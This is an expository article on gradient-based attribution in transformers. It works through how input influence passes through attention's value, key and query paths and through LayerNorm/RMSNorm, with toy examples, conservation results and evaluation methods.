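# Gradient-based attribution in transformers: how input influence passes through attention and layer normalisation

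## Gradients, attributions and the parts of a transformer layer

Gradient-based attribution explains a neural network's output using derivatives. An analyst picks one number the network has produced, such as the score a language model gives to "are" as the next word, and computes how fast that number changes when each part of the input changes slightly. The derivatives yield one score per token (a word or piece of a word). This score, called the token's attribution, estimates how much the token contributed to the chosen output. The method takes little computation because it needs only one forward and one backward run of the network, using the same backpropagation that trains it.

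In a transformer, a token can affect the output in several ways at once. Attention may copy the token's content to another position. The token may also change how much attention copies, from itself or from other tokens, and the number a normalisation layer divides by. Backpropagation adds all these effects together, while many attribution methods deliberately leave some out. Two heatmaps of the same sentence can therefore differ even when both come from gradients of the same model. To interpret either one, it helps to know which internal quantities the input acted through.

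### One transformer layer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed the transformer for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The network first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers ($d = 512$ in their model), and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In a language model, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately.

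Let $h_i$ be the vector that enters the attention block at position $i$. Learned matrices turn it into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_i = W_K h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V h_i.$$

The query belongs to the position that receives information, the key and the value to the position that supplies it. For a receiving position $i$ and a source position $j$, the block computes an attention score $s_{ij}$, an attention weight $a_{ij}$ and finally an output $o_i$:

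$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

The middle formula, the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one over the source positions. In a model that generates text from left to right, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to $-\infty$, so their weights are zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, is meant to keep gradients from becoming too small. If the components of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where its gradient is extremely small. A score can therefore determine what a head copies even when the gradient with respect to that score is almost zero.

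A layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel (eight in the original model, with keys of length 64), and a further matrix $W_O$ maps their results back to $d$ numbers. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) merge $W_V$ and $W_O$ into a single matrix per head. This makes it easy to see that a head is a linear map of its inputs when the attention weights are held fixed, so all of its nonlinearity comes from those weights.

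A residual connection adds each block's output to its input, so the original embedding stays in the sum. The feed-forward block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, another matrix converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. Attributions usually start from a logit rather than a probability, since the probability of a class can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

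### Normalisation and where it sits

Between the blocks stand normalisation layers, which keep the vectors at a stable scale. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the version known as LayerNorm. In a transformer it takes the form

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{c=1}^{d} x_c, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{c=1}^{d}(x_c - \mu)^2 + \epsilon}.$$

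Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies component by component, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The index $c$ runs over the features of one token's vector, not over tokens or a batch of sentences. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022), a central paper on the subject, describes the corresponding $N$ in its formula as the number of tokens, but for a transformer's LayerNorm it is the number of features. Each position has its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which another token can alter only through what attention has already added to that position's vector.

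Many recent models, Llama 2 among them, use a simpler version that Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed. RMSNorm skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{c=1}^{d} x_c^2}.$$

When the mean of $x$ is zero, LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result (leaving aside $\beta$ and $\epsilon$). Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, and *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives the conditions under which centring the weights of the preceding linear layer can replace it without changing the model's predictions. The division is the nonlinear step in both versions. It also makes both insensitive to scale, because doubling $x$ doubles the divisor and leaves the result unchanged.

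The original transformer normalises after each residual addition, an arrangement now called post-norm. Writing $F$ for an attention or feed-forward block,

$$\text{post-norm: } x \leftarrow \mathrm{LN}(x + F(x)), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } x \leftarrow x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard, because post-norm makes training unstable. Pre-norm models add one last normalisation before the logits. *Peri-LN* (2025) gives Llama 3 as an example, and studies a newer placement that normalises both the input and the output of each block. Placement matters for attribution because every route from an embedding to a logit in a post-norm model passes through every normalisation above it, while the residual connection in a pre-norm model carries the embedding past all of them except the last.

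### From a gradient to a score per token

Let $f$ be the chosen output, let $x_i$ now stand for the embedding of token $i$, and let $g_i = \partial f / \partial x_i$ be the gradient there. For small changes $\delta_i$ in the embeddings, the first-order Taylor expansion says

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i g_i^\top \delta_i.$$

Simonyan and colleagues used this approximation on images, taking the size of the derivative as a measure of sensitivity. The pixels with the largest derivatives are those that need to change least to change the class score most. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) applied the idea to word embeddings. An embedding has hundreds of components, so $g_i$ has to be reduced to a single number. One option is its length, $\lVert g_i \rVert$. This gradient norm is never negative, so it cannot show whether a token supports the output or counts against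 it.

Gradient × Input instead takes the dot product $g_i^\top x_i$, which keeps the sign. This is a first-order estimate of how much the output would drop if the embedding of token $i$ were replaced by zeros, as setting $\delta_i = -x_i$ in the Taylor formula shows. Its accuracy depends on how close to linear the function is between $x_i$ and zero.

The gradient and Gradient × Input can rank inputs in opposite orders even when the function is linear. Ancona et al. (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a capital $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$ that grows from two investments, $x_1 = 100{,}000$ and $x_2 = 1{,}000$ dollars. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the capital if it goes into the second investment. Gradient × Input gives 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the present capital came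 from the first. Ancona et al. call the gradient a local attribution and Gradient × Input a global one.

On a curved function Gradient × Input can fail badly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. Going from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ raises the output from 0 to 1, yet the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the input gets no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual one:

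$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)^\top \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct total of 1. This method requires 20 to 300 gradient computations instead of one, as well as a choice of baseline (for text, often the zero embedding). Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) object in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that in ordinary use nobody has a criterion for choosing a good baseline.

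### Products, paths and detaching

Ancona and colleagues write the gradient of a feed-forward network as a sum over all paths from input to output, in which each path contributes the product of the local derivatives along it. Transformers add something that their formula excludes: places where the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Let $y = u(x)\,v(x)$. The product rule gives

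$$\frac{dy}{dx} = u'(x)\,v(x) + u(x)\,v'(x).$$

The first term measures the influence of $x$ along the path through $u$, with $v$ held at its current value, and the second measures the influence along the path through $v$.

Detaching $u$ means treating it as a constant in the backward pass while leaving the forward pass unchanged. The first term of the gradient then disappears, leaving $u(x)\,v'(x)$. In the PyTorch library, the call for this is `detach()`.

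Two examples show the effect of detaching $u$. If $u(x) = v(x) = x$ and $x = 3$, the output is 9. Each path contributes 3 to the gradient, so Gradient × Input gives $6 \cdot 3 = 18$, twice the output. Detaching $u$ leaves a gradient of 3 and a score of 9, equal to the output. If instead $u(x) = 1/x$ and $v(x) = x$, then $y = 1$ for any nonzero $x$. At $x = 3$, the paths contribute $-1/3$ and $+1/3$, which cancel, so Gradient × Input gives 0. Detaching $u$ leaves only the $+1/3$, and the score is 1, again equal to the output.

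The zero in the second case is correct, since no change to $x$ would change $y$. The detached score is computed as if $x$ changed while the divisor stayed fixed. No real edit to the input does this, so nudging the input and rerunning the network would not reproduce a detached gradient. A detached gradient is generally not the true derivative, but this does not determine whether it makes a better explanation.

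A transformer layer contains both kinds of product. Attention multiplies $a_{ij}$ by $v_j$. The value path runs through $v_j$ with the attention weights $a_{ij}$ fixed. The score path runs through the scores that produce $a_{ij}$, and it divides into a key path and a query path. Normalisation multiplies the centred vector by $1/\sigma$, and the standard-deviation path runs through $\sigma$ (or through $r$ in RMSNorm).

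### Conservation and relevance propagation

Both toy examples came out "right" after detaching in one particular sense: the attribution equalled the output. Conservation is the general form of this property. It requires

$$\sum_i R_i = f(x)$$

for the attributions $R_i$, apart from whatever share goes to bias terms, the constants that a network adds regardless of its input. Integrated Gradients satisfies a version of it called completeness, in which the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. For Gradient × Input the answer depends on the function. If scaling the whole input by $c$ scales the output by $c^k$, the scores sum to $k f(x)$, by a theorem of Euler's. A ReLU network without biases has $k = 1$ and conserves exactly. The square above has $k = 2$, and the constant has $k = 0$.

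Conservation alone is a weak requirement, because assigning the entire output to the first token would satisfy it. Reasonable methods can also satisfy it and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the input $(1, 3)$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could appear, assigns half to each. Both attributions sum to the output of 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either one somewhat subjective.

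Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) builds conservation into every step. It starts with the output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, under a fixed rule for each type of layer. In a linear layer with inputs $z_i$, weights $w_{ij}$ and outputs $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, each input receives a share in proportion to what it put in:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

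Ancona and colleagues proved that this rule is equivalent to Gradient × Input with the derivative of each nonlinearity replaced by the ratio of its output to its input, and that the two methods coincide for ReLU networks. Products need their own rules, which differ between LRP variants. CP-LRP detaches the attention weights and the standard deviation, while AttnLRP detaches only the standard deviation and also propagates relevance through the attention scores. Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP in general because two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions. Detaching has the same problem, since there is a factor to detach when code computes $x^2$ as $x \cdot x$ but not when it calls a squaring function.

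### Tests of an attribution

The most direct check is leave-one-out, which removes or masks one token, runs the model again and records the change in the output. It measures an effect on the real model and needs one extra run per token, but it misses effects that tokens have jointly. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero. Ancona and colleagues saw a related effect when they deleted pixels from a handwritten digit. Deleting the pixels ranked highest by one-at-a-time removal had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 deletions the ranking from Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. They also proved that none of the methods they compared can predict the effect of removing every possible subset of features unless the model behaves linearly, because a single number per feature cannot represent interactions.

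Deletion and insertion curves test a whole ranking of input parts by importance. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes the deletion test as removing parts of the input from most to least important and plotting the class probability against the fraction removed. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the most important parts first, so a larger area is better. Ali and colleagues use similar tests for text. Their activation test starts with a sentence of "UNK" (unknown-word) tokens and restores the original words in order of decreasing relevance. Their pruning test replaces words in order of increasing absolute relevance and records the squared change in the logits, with a smaller change being better. The areas under such curves can be used to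 compare methods on one model, but *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) warns that curves from models with differently calibrated probabilities are not directly comparable, and rescales each curve by its own minimum and maximum.

*Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*, from the benchmark *ERASER* (2019), ask about a selected set of tokens $r$, such as the top-ranked tenth. With $p$ the probability of the predicted class,

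$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

A high comprehensiveness score means that removing the selected tokens greatly lowers the model's confidence in its prediction, and a low sufficiency score means that keeping only those tokens barely lowers it. Both scores can be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) wrapped classifiers in a procedure that detects shortened inputs and changes the prediction only for those inputs. On a dataset of medical evidence, the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's accuracy score stayed at 58.2.

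That trick works because a text with missing words is easy to distinguish from a normal one, which also weakens every removal test, even with an honest model. The output may drop because the token mattered, or only because the model was not trained on such texts. Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on empirical evaluation because they could not separate the artefacts of perturbed data from faults of the model or of the attribution method. To reduce this problem, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, average the prediction over the words that could fill the gap. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends also training the model on texts with missing tokens. This almost eliminated the differences in accuracy between ways of removing tokens, but the explanation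 then applies to the retrained model, not to one already in use. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a second model to rewrite the important words. For an instruction-tuned Gemma model, these rewrites stayed within the normal range of inputs, whereas erasing the words, masking them or hiding them from attention often did not.

A test without any removal compares attributions with annotated evidence. Arras and colleagues use subject-verb agreement. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the evidence for "are" over "is" is the word "keys", so they explain the difference between the two logits and check whether the subject scores highly, over some 29,000 samples. They report four measures:

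- the pointing game, which asks whether one of the top $k$ tokens belongs to the evidence (with $k = 2$);
- mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the best rank that an evidence token reaches;
- relevance mass accuracy, the share of all positive relevance that falls on the evidence;
- per-token accuracy, which counts a token as correct if it is positive inside the evidence and zero or negative outside it.

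The inputs here are ordinary sentences, which is an advantage, but annotations record what ought to matter, and a model may rely on something else. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf, outside any box drawn around the insect, also received attribution, perhaps correctly. Results also depend on the measure. In the comparison by Arras and colleagues, the best method scored between 0.50 and 0.61 on per-token accuracy, where random numbers score 0.50, although several methods did far better than chance on the other three measures. Arras and colleagues concluded that the sign of an attribution does not separate evidence from the rest of the sentence in the way per-token accuracy assumes.

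## Inside an attention head: the value, key and query paths

Differentiating a head's output, $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, separates the value, key and query paths exactly and shows what each one contributes.

### The three terms of the gradient

Take one receiving position $i$ and change all the values, keys and queries slightly. The output changes by

$$do_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, dv_j + \sum_j v_j\, da_{ij}.$$

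The sum with $dv_j$ is the value path. To work out the other sum, one has to know how the weights respond to the scores. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$da_{ij} = a_{ij}\Big(ds_{ij} - \sum_m a_{im}\, ds_{im}\Big).$$

A weight grows only if its score rises by more than the weighted average of all the scores. If every score rises by the same amount, no weight changes. Substituting this expression and collecting the terms that belong to each score leads to

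$$\sum_j v_j\, da_{ij} = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(v_j - o_i)\, ds_{ij}.$$

The factor $v_j - o_i$ is the direction in which the output moves when attention to token $j$ increases, from the current mixture $o_i$ towards $v_j$. Extra attention to a token therefore has no effect if its value already equals the mixture.

Finally, $s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, so a score changes by $(q_i^\top dk_j + k_j^\top dq_i)/\sqrt{d_k}$. Putting in the matrices that produce values, keys and queries from the vectors $h$ gives the derivative of the output at position $i$ with respect to token $m$:

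$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial h_m} = \underbrace{a_{im} W_V}_{\text{value}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{a_{im}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,(v_m - o_i)\, q_i^\top W_K}_{\text{key}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\mathbf{1}[m=i]}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_j a_{ij}\,(v_j - o_i)\, k_j^\top W_Q}_{\text{query}}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[m=i]$ equals 1 if token $m$ is at the receiving position and 0 otherwise. Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, derive the same three terms, which they call value transport, key gating and query gating, and check them against automatic differentiation and finite differences.

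The value term is the token's own content, scaled by the attention the token receives. When a word occurs several times in a text, the value terms of its occurrences add up. *Context Staircase* (2026) splits the training gradient of a word's embedding into the same three parts. It writes the value part in terms of the total attention weight the word receives across all its occurrences.

The key term is more restricted. No matter how token $m$ changes, its key can move the output only along the direction $v_m - o_i$, because the key affects only how much attention token $m$ receives.

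The query term exists only for the token at the receiving position. When a language model predicts the next word, the last position supplies the query in every layer, and earlier words can affect this query only through information lower layers have copied there. In a model with a single attention layer, an earlier word therefore has a value path and a key path to the prediction but no query path.

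To get from the vector $o_i$ to the chosen output $f$, let $\lambda_i = \partial f / \partial o_i$ be the gradient that arrives at the head's output. The sensitivity of $f$ to an attention weight is then $g_{ij} = \partial f / \partial a_{ij} = \lambda_i^\top v_j$. (In this section $g$ always denotes this sensitivity, not the gradient at an embedding.) With $\bar g_i = \sum_j a_{ij} g_{ij}$ for its weighted average, the gradient at a score is

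$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\,(g_{ij} - \bar g_i),$$

and the gradients at the query and the keys are sums of these:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial q_i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{ij}}\, k_j, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial k_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{ij}}\, q_i.$$

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) gives these formulas with the training loss in place of $f$. The key and query paths both depend on the score gradient, so if it is close to zero for every score, both paths contribute almost nothing to the input gradient.

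Heads in current models contain a few more steps, but these are linear and preserve the split into value, key and query terms. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, write out the paths for Llama-style heads, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position (rotary position embedding, or RoPE). In the backward pass, only the key and query terms need the inverse rotation. The output matrix $W_O$ enters all three terms through $\lambda_i$.

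### A head small enough to compute by hand

Suppose a head has two source tokens, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$. Each is a single number that serves as both key and value, and a separate input $q = 1$ supplies the query. The scores are 1 and −1, the softmax weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is $0.881 - 0.119 = 0.762$. This output is the number to explain, so $\lambda = 1$ and $g_j = x_j$.

Along the value path, the gradient at each source token is its attention weight. Multiplying this gradient by the token gives 0.881 for $x_1$ and −0.119 for $x_2$.

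Along the key path, the gradient at $x_1$ is $0.881 \times (1 - 0.762) \times q = 0.210$, and at $x_2$ it is $0.119 \times (-1 - 0.762) \times q = -0.210$. Because $x_2$ is also negative, Gradient × Input assigns +0.210 to each token. The query receives $0.210 \times 1 + (-0.210) \times (-1) = 0.420$.

The last column of the table shows how far the output actually falls when one input is set to zero and the head is rerun.

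| Input | Value path | Key path | Query path | Gradient × Input | Fall in output when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | 0.881 | 0.210 | – | 1.091 | 1.031 |
| $x_2 = -1$ | −0.119 | 0.210 | – | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| $q = 1$ | – | – | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.762 |
| Total | 0.762 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 1.602 | 1.823 |

The value path alone gives the wrong sign for the influence of $x_2$ on the output. This token has a negative value, which lowers the output, but it also has a negative key, which keeps its attention weight small. If $x_2$ rises from −1 to −0.9 and the weights stay fixed, the output rises by 0.012. In the actual head, the weight on $x_2$ also grows, from 0.119 to 0.130, at the expense of $x_1$, and the output falls from 0.762 to 0.753. Setting $x_2$ to zero gives weights of 0.731 on $x_1$ and 0.269 on $x_2$, and an output of 0.731.

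Whether $x_2$ raises or lowers the output depends on how it is removed. If an analyst sets $x_2$ to zero, it still takes part in the softmax and draws attention away from $x_1$. If the analyst masks $x_2$ instead, it receives no attention, $x_1$ gets the full weight, and the output rises from 0.762 to 1. By the masking test, $x_2$ was lowering the output, so the value path has the right sign. Gradient × Input estimates the effect of replacing an embedding with zeros, so zeroing is the fair comparison for it, whereas masking measures the effect of a different change.

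The query does not have this ambiguity. Setting $q = 0$ makes both scores zero, so the head averages 1 and −1 and outputs zero. The value path attributes nothing to $q$, because $q$ has no value vector for the head to copy. Gradient × Input attributes 0.420 to it, a little over half of the actual drop in output.

In self-attention, one of the source tokens would also supply the query. If that token is $x_1$, its attribution becomes $1.091 + 0.420 = 1.511$. Setting it to zero as key, value and query together lowers the output by only 1.262, so the full gradient now overestimates the effect. Keeping every path guarantees the correct derivative at the current input, but not an accurate estimate of a large change's effect.

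In trained models, too, the attention scores can reverse a conclusion that the value path alone would support. Do and Thai tested whether a small change in a token's vector grows or shrinks as it passes through an attention block and its residual connection, first with the attention weights fixed and then with them free to respond. At one position in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium, they found a 47-dimensional subspace in which every change shrinks when the weights are fixed and grows when they are free. They also found such subspaces in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B at every depth they tried, though the sizes varied widely. In most of the directions they sampled from these subspaces, the query path caused the reversal. In some, the reversal required both the query and key paths.

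That last result follows from how vectors add. The three terms sum exactly to the full gradient, but the length of a sum also depends on the angles between its parts, so the gradient's length can't be found by adding the lengths of the separate paths. There is little evidence about how common the reversals are, because the comparison across models used two prompts per model and randomly chosen 64-dimensional subspaces. In the GPT-2 case, a random search found no reversing direction within its budget, so an arbitrary small change to a token is unlikely to be in one.

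### Why the attributions do not add up to the output

The attributions in the toy head sum to 1.602, while the output is 0.762. The excess of 0.840 has an exact formula. Consider the key path with one receiving position. Gradient × Input for the key of token $j$ is the score gradient times $q^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, which is the score $s_j$ itself. Summing over the tokens gives

$$\sum_j a_j\,(g_j - \bar g)\, s_j = \mathrm{Cov}_a(s, g),$$

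the covariance between scores and sensitivities when the attention weights serve as probabilities. The query path produces the same sum, because a score is linear in the query just as it is linear in the key. The value path contributes $\sum_j a_j g_j = \lambda^\top o$, which is what conservation requires. Altogether,

$$\sum R = \lambda^\top o + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_a(s, g),$$

provided that the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ come without added bias vectors. In the toy head the scores and the values are the same two numbers, 1 and −1, so the covariance is simply their variance, $1 - 0.762^2 = 0.420$. Twice that is the missing 0.840.

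The covariance is also the rate at which the output would change if all the scores were scaled up together, making attention sharper. It is positive if the head attends most to tokens that raise the output, and negative if it attends most to tokens that lower it. It is zero if the scores are unrelated to what the values contribute, but a trained head with a function has presumably learned to relate the two. Gradient × Input therefore normally violates conservation in attention, by an amount that differs from head to head.

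Ali and colleagues state this result as their Proposition 3.1. They consider a head with two input sequences, tokens $x_j$ that supply keys and values and tokens $x'_i$ that supply queries, and they leave out $W_V$ as a separate linear layer. They assume that the head's inputs and its scores are centred, meaning that $\sum_j a_{ij} x_j = 0$ and $\sum_j a_{ij} s_{ij} = 0$ for every receiving position $i$. Then, with $y_i$ for the head's outputs,

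$$\sum_j R(x_j) + \sum_i R(x'_i) = \sum_i R(y_i) + 2 \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(s_i, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}.$$

Taken literally, the centring assumption is odd, because the weighted mean $\sum_j a_{ij} x_j$ is the head's output $y_i$, and it means that the head outputs zero everywhere. Ali and colleagues explain that they make the assumption mainly to get a simple equation, and they give a more general version in an appendix. The two extra terms there are $\mathbb{E}[(s - \mathbb{E}[s])\,x]$ and $\mathbb{E}[s\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])]$, with the attention weights as probabilities. Either one multiplies out to the covariance, $\mathbb{E}[s x] - \mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[x]$, so the proposition holds without the assumption. The toy head, where both means are 0.762 rather than zero, confirms this. There $\mathbb{E}[sx] = 1$ and the product of the means is 0.580, so the difference is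 again 0.420.

Ali and colleagues conclude that Gradient × Input may over- or underrepresent some heads in an explanation. They propose detaching the attention weights, which removes the covariance terms and leaves the value path. In the toy head this restores conservation exactly, with $0.881 - 0.119 = 0.762$, but the resulting attributions fit the zeroing test worst, with the wrong sign for $x_2$ and zero for $q$. The effects of zeroing sum to 1.823, so they do not conserve the output. In this example, an analyst has a reason to prefer the value path when dividing the output into shares, and to keep the gradient through the scores when predicting what happens if an input goes to zero.

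### When the score gradient vanishes

Keeping the scores helps only as long as their gradient carries a signal. Because the weights sum to one, the difference $g_j - \bar g$ equals $\sum_k a_k (g_j - g_k)$, and the score gradient takes the form

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j} = a_j \sum_k a_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) uses this pairwise form with the letters swapped, so $s$ is the weight and $a$ is the score. Each term compares two tokens, and the pair matters only if both tokens receive attention and the output responds differently to them.

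When one token has a weight near 1, every pair includes at least one token with a weight near 0. Every term is therefore tiny, and the score gradient is close to 0 for all tokens, including the one that receives nearly all the attention. The toy head reaches this state as the query grows. For a general $q$, its larger weight is $1/(1 + e^{-2q})$ and its output is $\tanh q$.

| Query $q$ | Larger attention weight | Fall in output when $q$ is set to zero | Gradient × Input for $q$ |
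|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |

At $q = 5$ the query determines the whole output, but Gradient × Input attributes less than a thousandth of the output to it. The derivative is correct, because a slightly larger or smaller query would still send all the attention to $x_1$, but it doesn't show what would happen without the query. As a result, Gradient × Input attributes less to a query the more strongly that query selects one token.

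*AtP* (2024) documents the same failure in language models for attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing an internal activation by multiplying the change in that activation by the gradient. Comparing estimated with true effects revealed many false negatives, which are components with a large effect but a small estimate, especially among keys and queries. The remedy avoids the derivative of the softmax by computing the new attention weights exactly, then multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient at the weights. For the toy head with $q = 5$, removing the query moves the weights from almost 1 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying these changes by the sensitivities 1 and −1 gives the correct fall of 0.9999. The result is exact here because the output is linear in the weights, but in a deep network the later layers still add error.

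The tokens can also fail to differ. If all the attended tokens have the same sensitivity $g$, every difference $g_j - g_k$ is zero, however evenly the head spreads its attention. Do and Thai combine both conditions in a bound on the query term:

$$\big\lVert J^{\text{query}}_i \big\rVert \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert W_{VO}\rVert\,\lVert W_{QK}\rVert\; D_i^2\;\Big(1 - \sum_j a_{ij}^2\Big).$$

Here $J^{\text{query}}_i$ is the query term of the gradient, $W_{VO}$ combines the value and output matrices, $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices, and $D_i$ is the largest distance between any two attended token vectors. The last factor goes to zero as one attention weight approaches 1, and $D_i$ goes to zero as the attended vectors become identical. In the toy head at $q = 1$, the bound is $\tfrac12 \cdot 2^2 \cdot 0.210 = 0.420$, which equals the gradient at the query. In general, the query term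 may be far smaller than the bound, because the query only has an effect along directions in which the attended tokens differ. If the token vectors all lie on one line, the query path can move the output along at most one direction, even in a model with thousands of dimensions.

### Attention self-repair

Agreement among the attended tokens damages attributions more than it may seem to, because it can be useful for a head to attend to several tokens with the same content. Edin and colleagues call the result attention self-repair. In their example, three tokens have attention weights $[0.5, 0.5, 0]$ and values $[1, 1, 0]$, so the output is 1. If the score of token 1 is lowered until its weight is zero, the softmax shifts that weight to token 2, which has the same value, and the output stays at 1. Lowering only the score of token 2 has no effect either. Lowering both scores shifts the attention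 to token 3, and the output falls to 0.

Leave-one-out also fails to detect the influence of redundant words, but here the same failure arises inside a single head. Edin and colleagues compare it to Judea Pearl's firing squad example, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have been fatal. Holding back one soldier at a time suggests that neither caused the death, because the other soldier's shot still kills the prisoner.

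The gradient does no better. The sensitivities to the weights are $g = [1, 1, 0]$, so the output depends on how much of each value the head copies. But the score gradient for token 1 is $0.5 \times [0.5 \times (1 - 1) + 0 \times (1 - 0)] = 0$, because raising the score increases the weight on token 1 and reduces the weight on token 2 by the same amount, and the two effects on the output cancel.

Weights are never exactly zero in a real softmax, so Edin and colleagues prove a version with a threshold $\epsilon$. Call a position significant if its weight exceeds $\epsilon$, and negligible otherwise. If $g$ is the same at all significant positions, then for every significant position $j$

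$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j}\right| \;\le\; \epsilon\, a_j \sum_{k\ \text{negligible}} |g_j - g_k|.$$

To prove this, note that in the pairwise formula the terms between two significant positions are zero by assumption, and every other term has a factor $a_k$ of at most $\epsilon$. The value vectors only need to have the same dot product with $\lambda$, so two tokens with quite different values can still repair each other for a particular logit.

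Suppose the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, with the same values as before. The output is 0.99, and the score gradient for token 1 is $0.495 \times 0.01 = 0.005$, which equals the bound for $\epsilon = 0.01$. Edin and colleagues attribute the small gradient to derivatives perturbing one score at a time, but that is only part of the explanation. Derivatives add, so the gradient for moving both scores together is $0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01$, which is still small. Tokens 1 and 2 act like a single token with a weight of 0.99, and the head is saturated in the same way as the toy head with a large query. The output falls only when both scores change together by a lot, and derivatives at the present weights don't measure the effect of such a large change. This is presumably why Edin and colleagues propose a correction that uses flatter weights, obtained by computing the softmax gradient at a raised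 temperature.

Only the key and query paths lose attribution. In the three-token example, tokens 1 and 2 still receive a share of 0.5 each through the value path. But the inputs that produced the query and keys favouring tokens 1 and 2 over token 3 receive no credit for that preference through this head.

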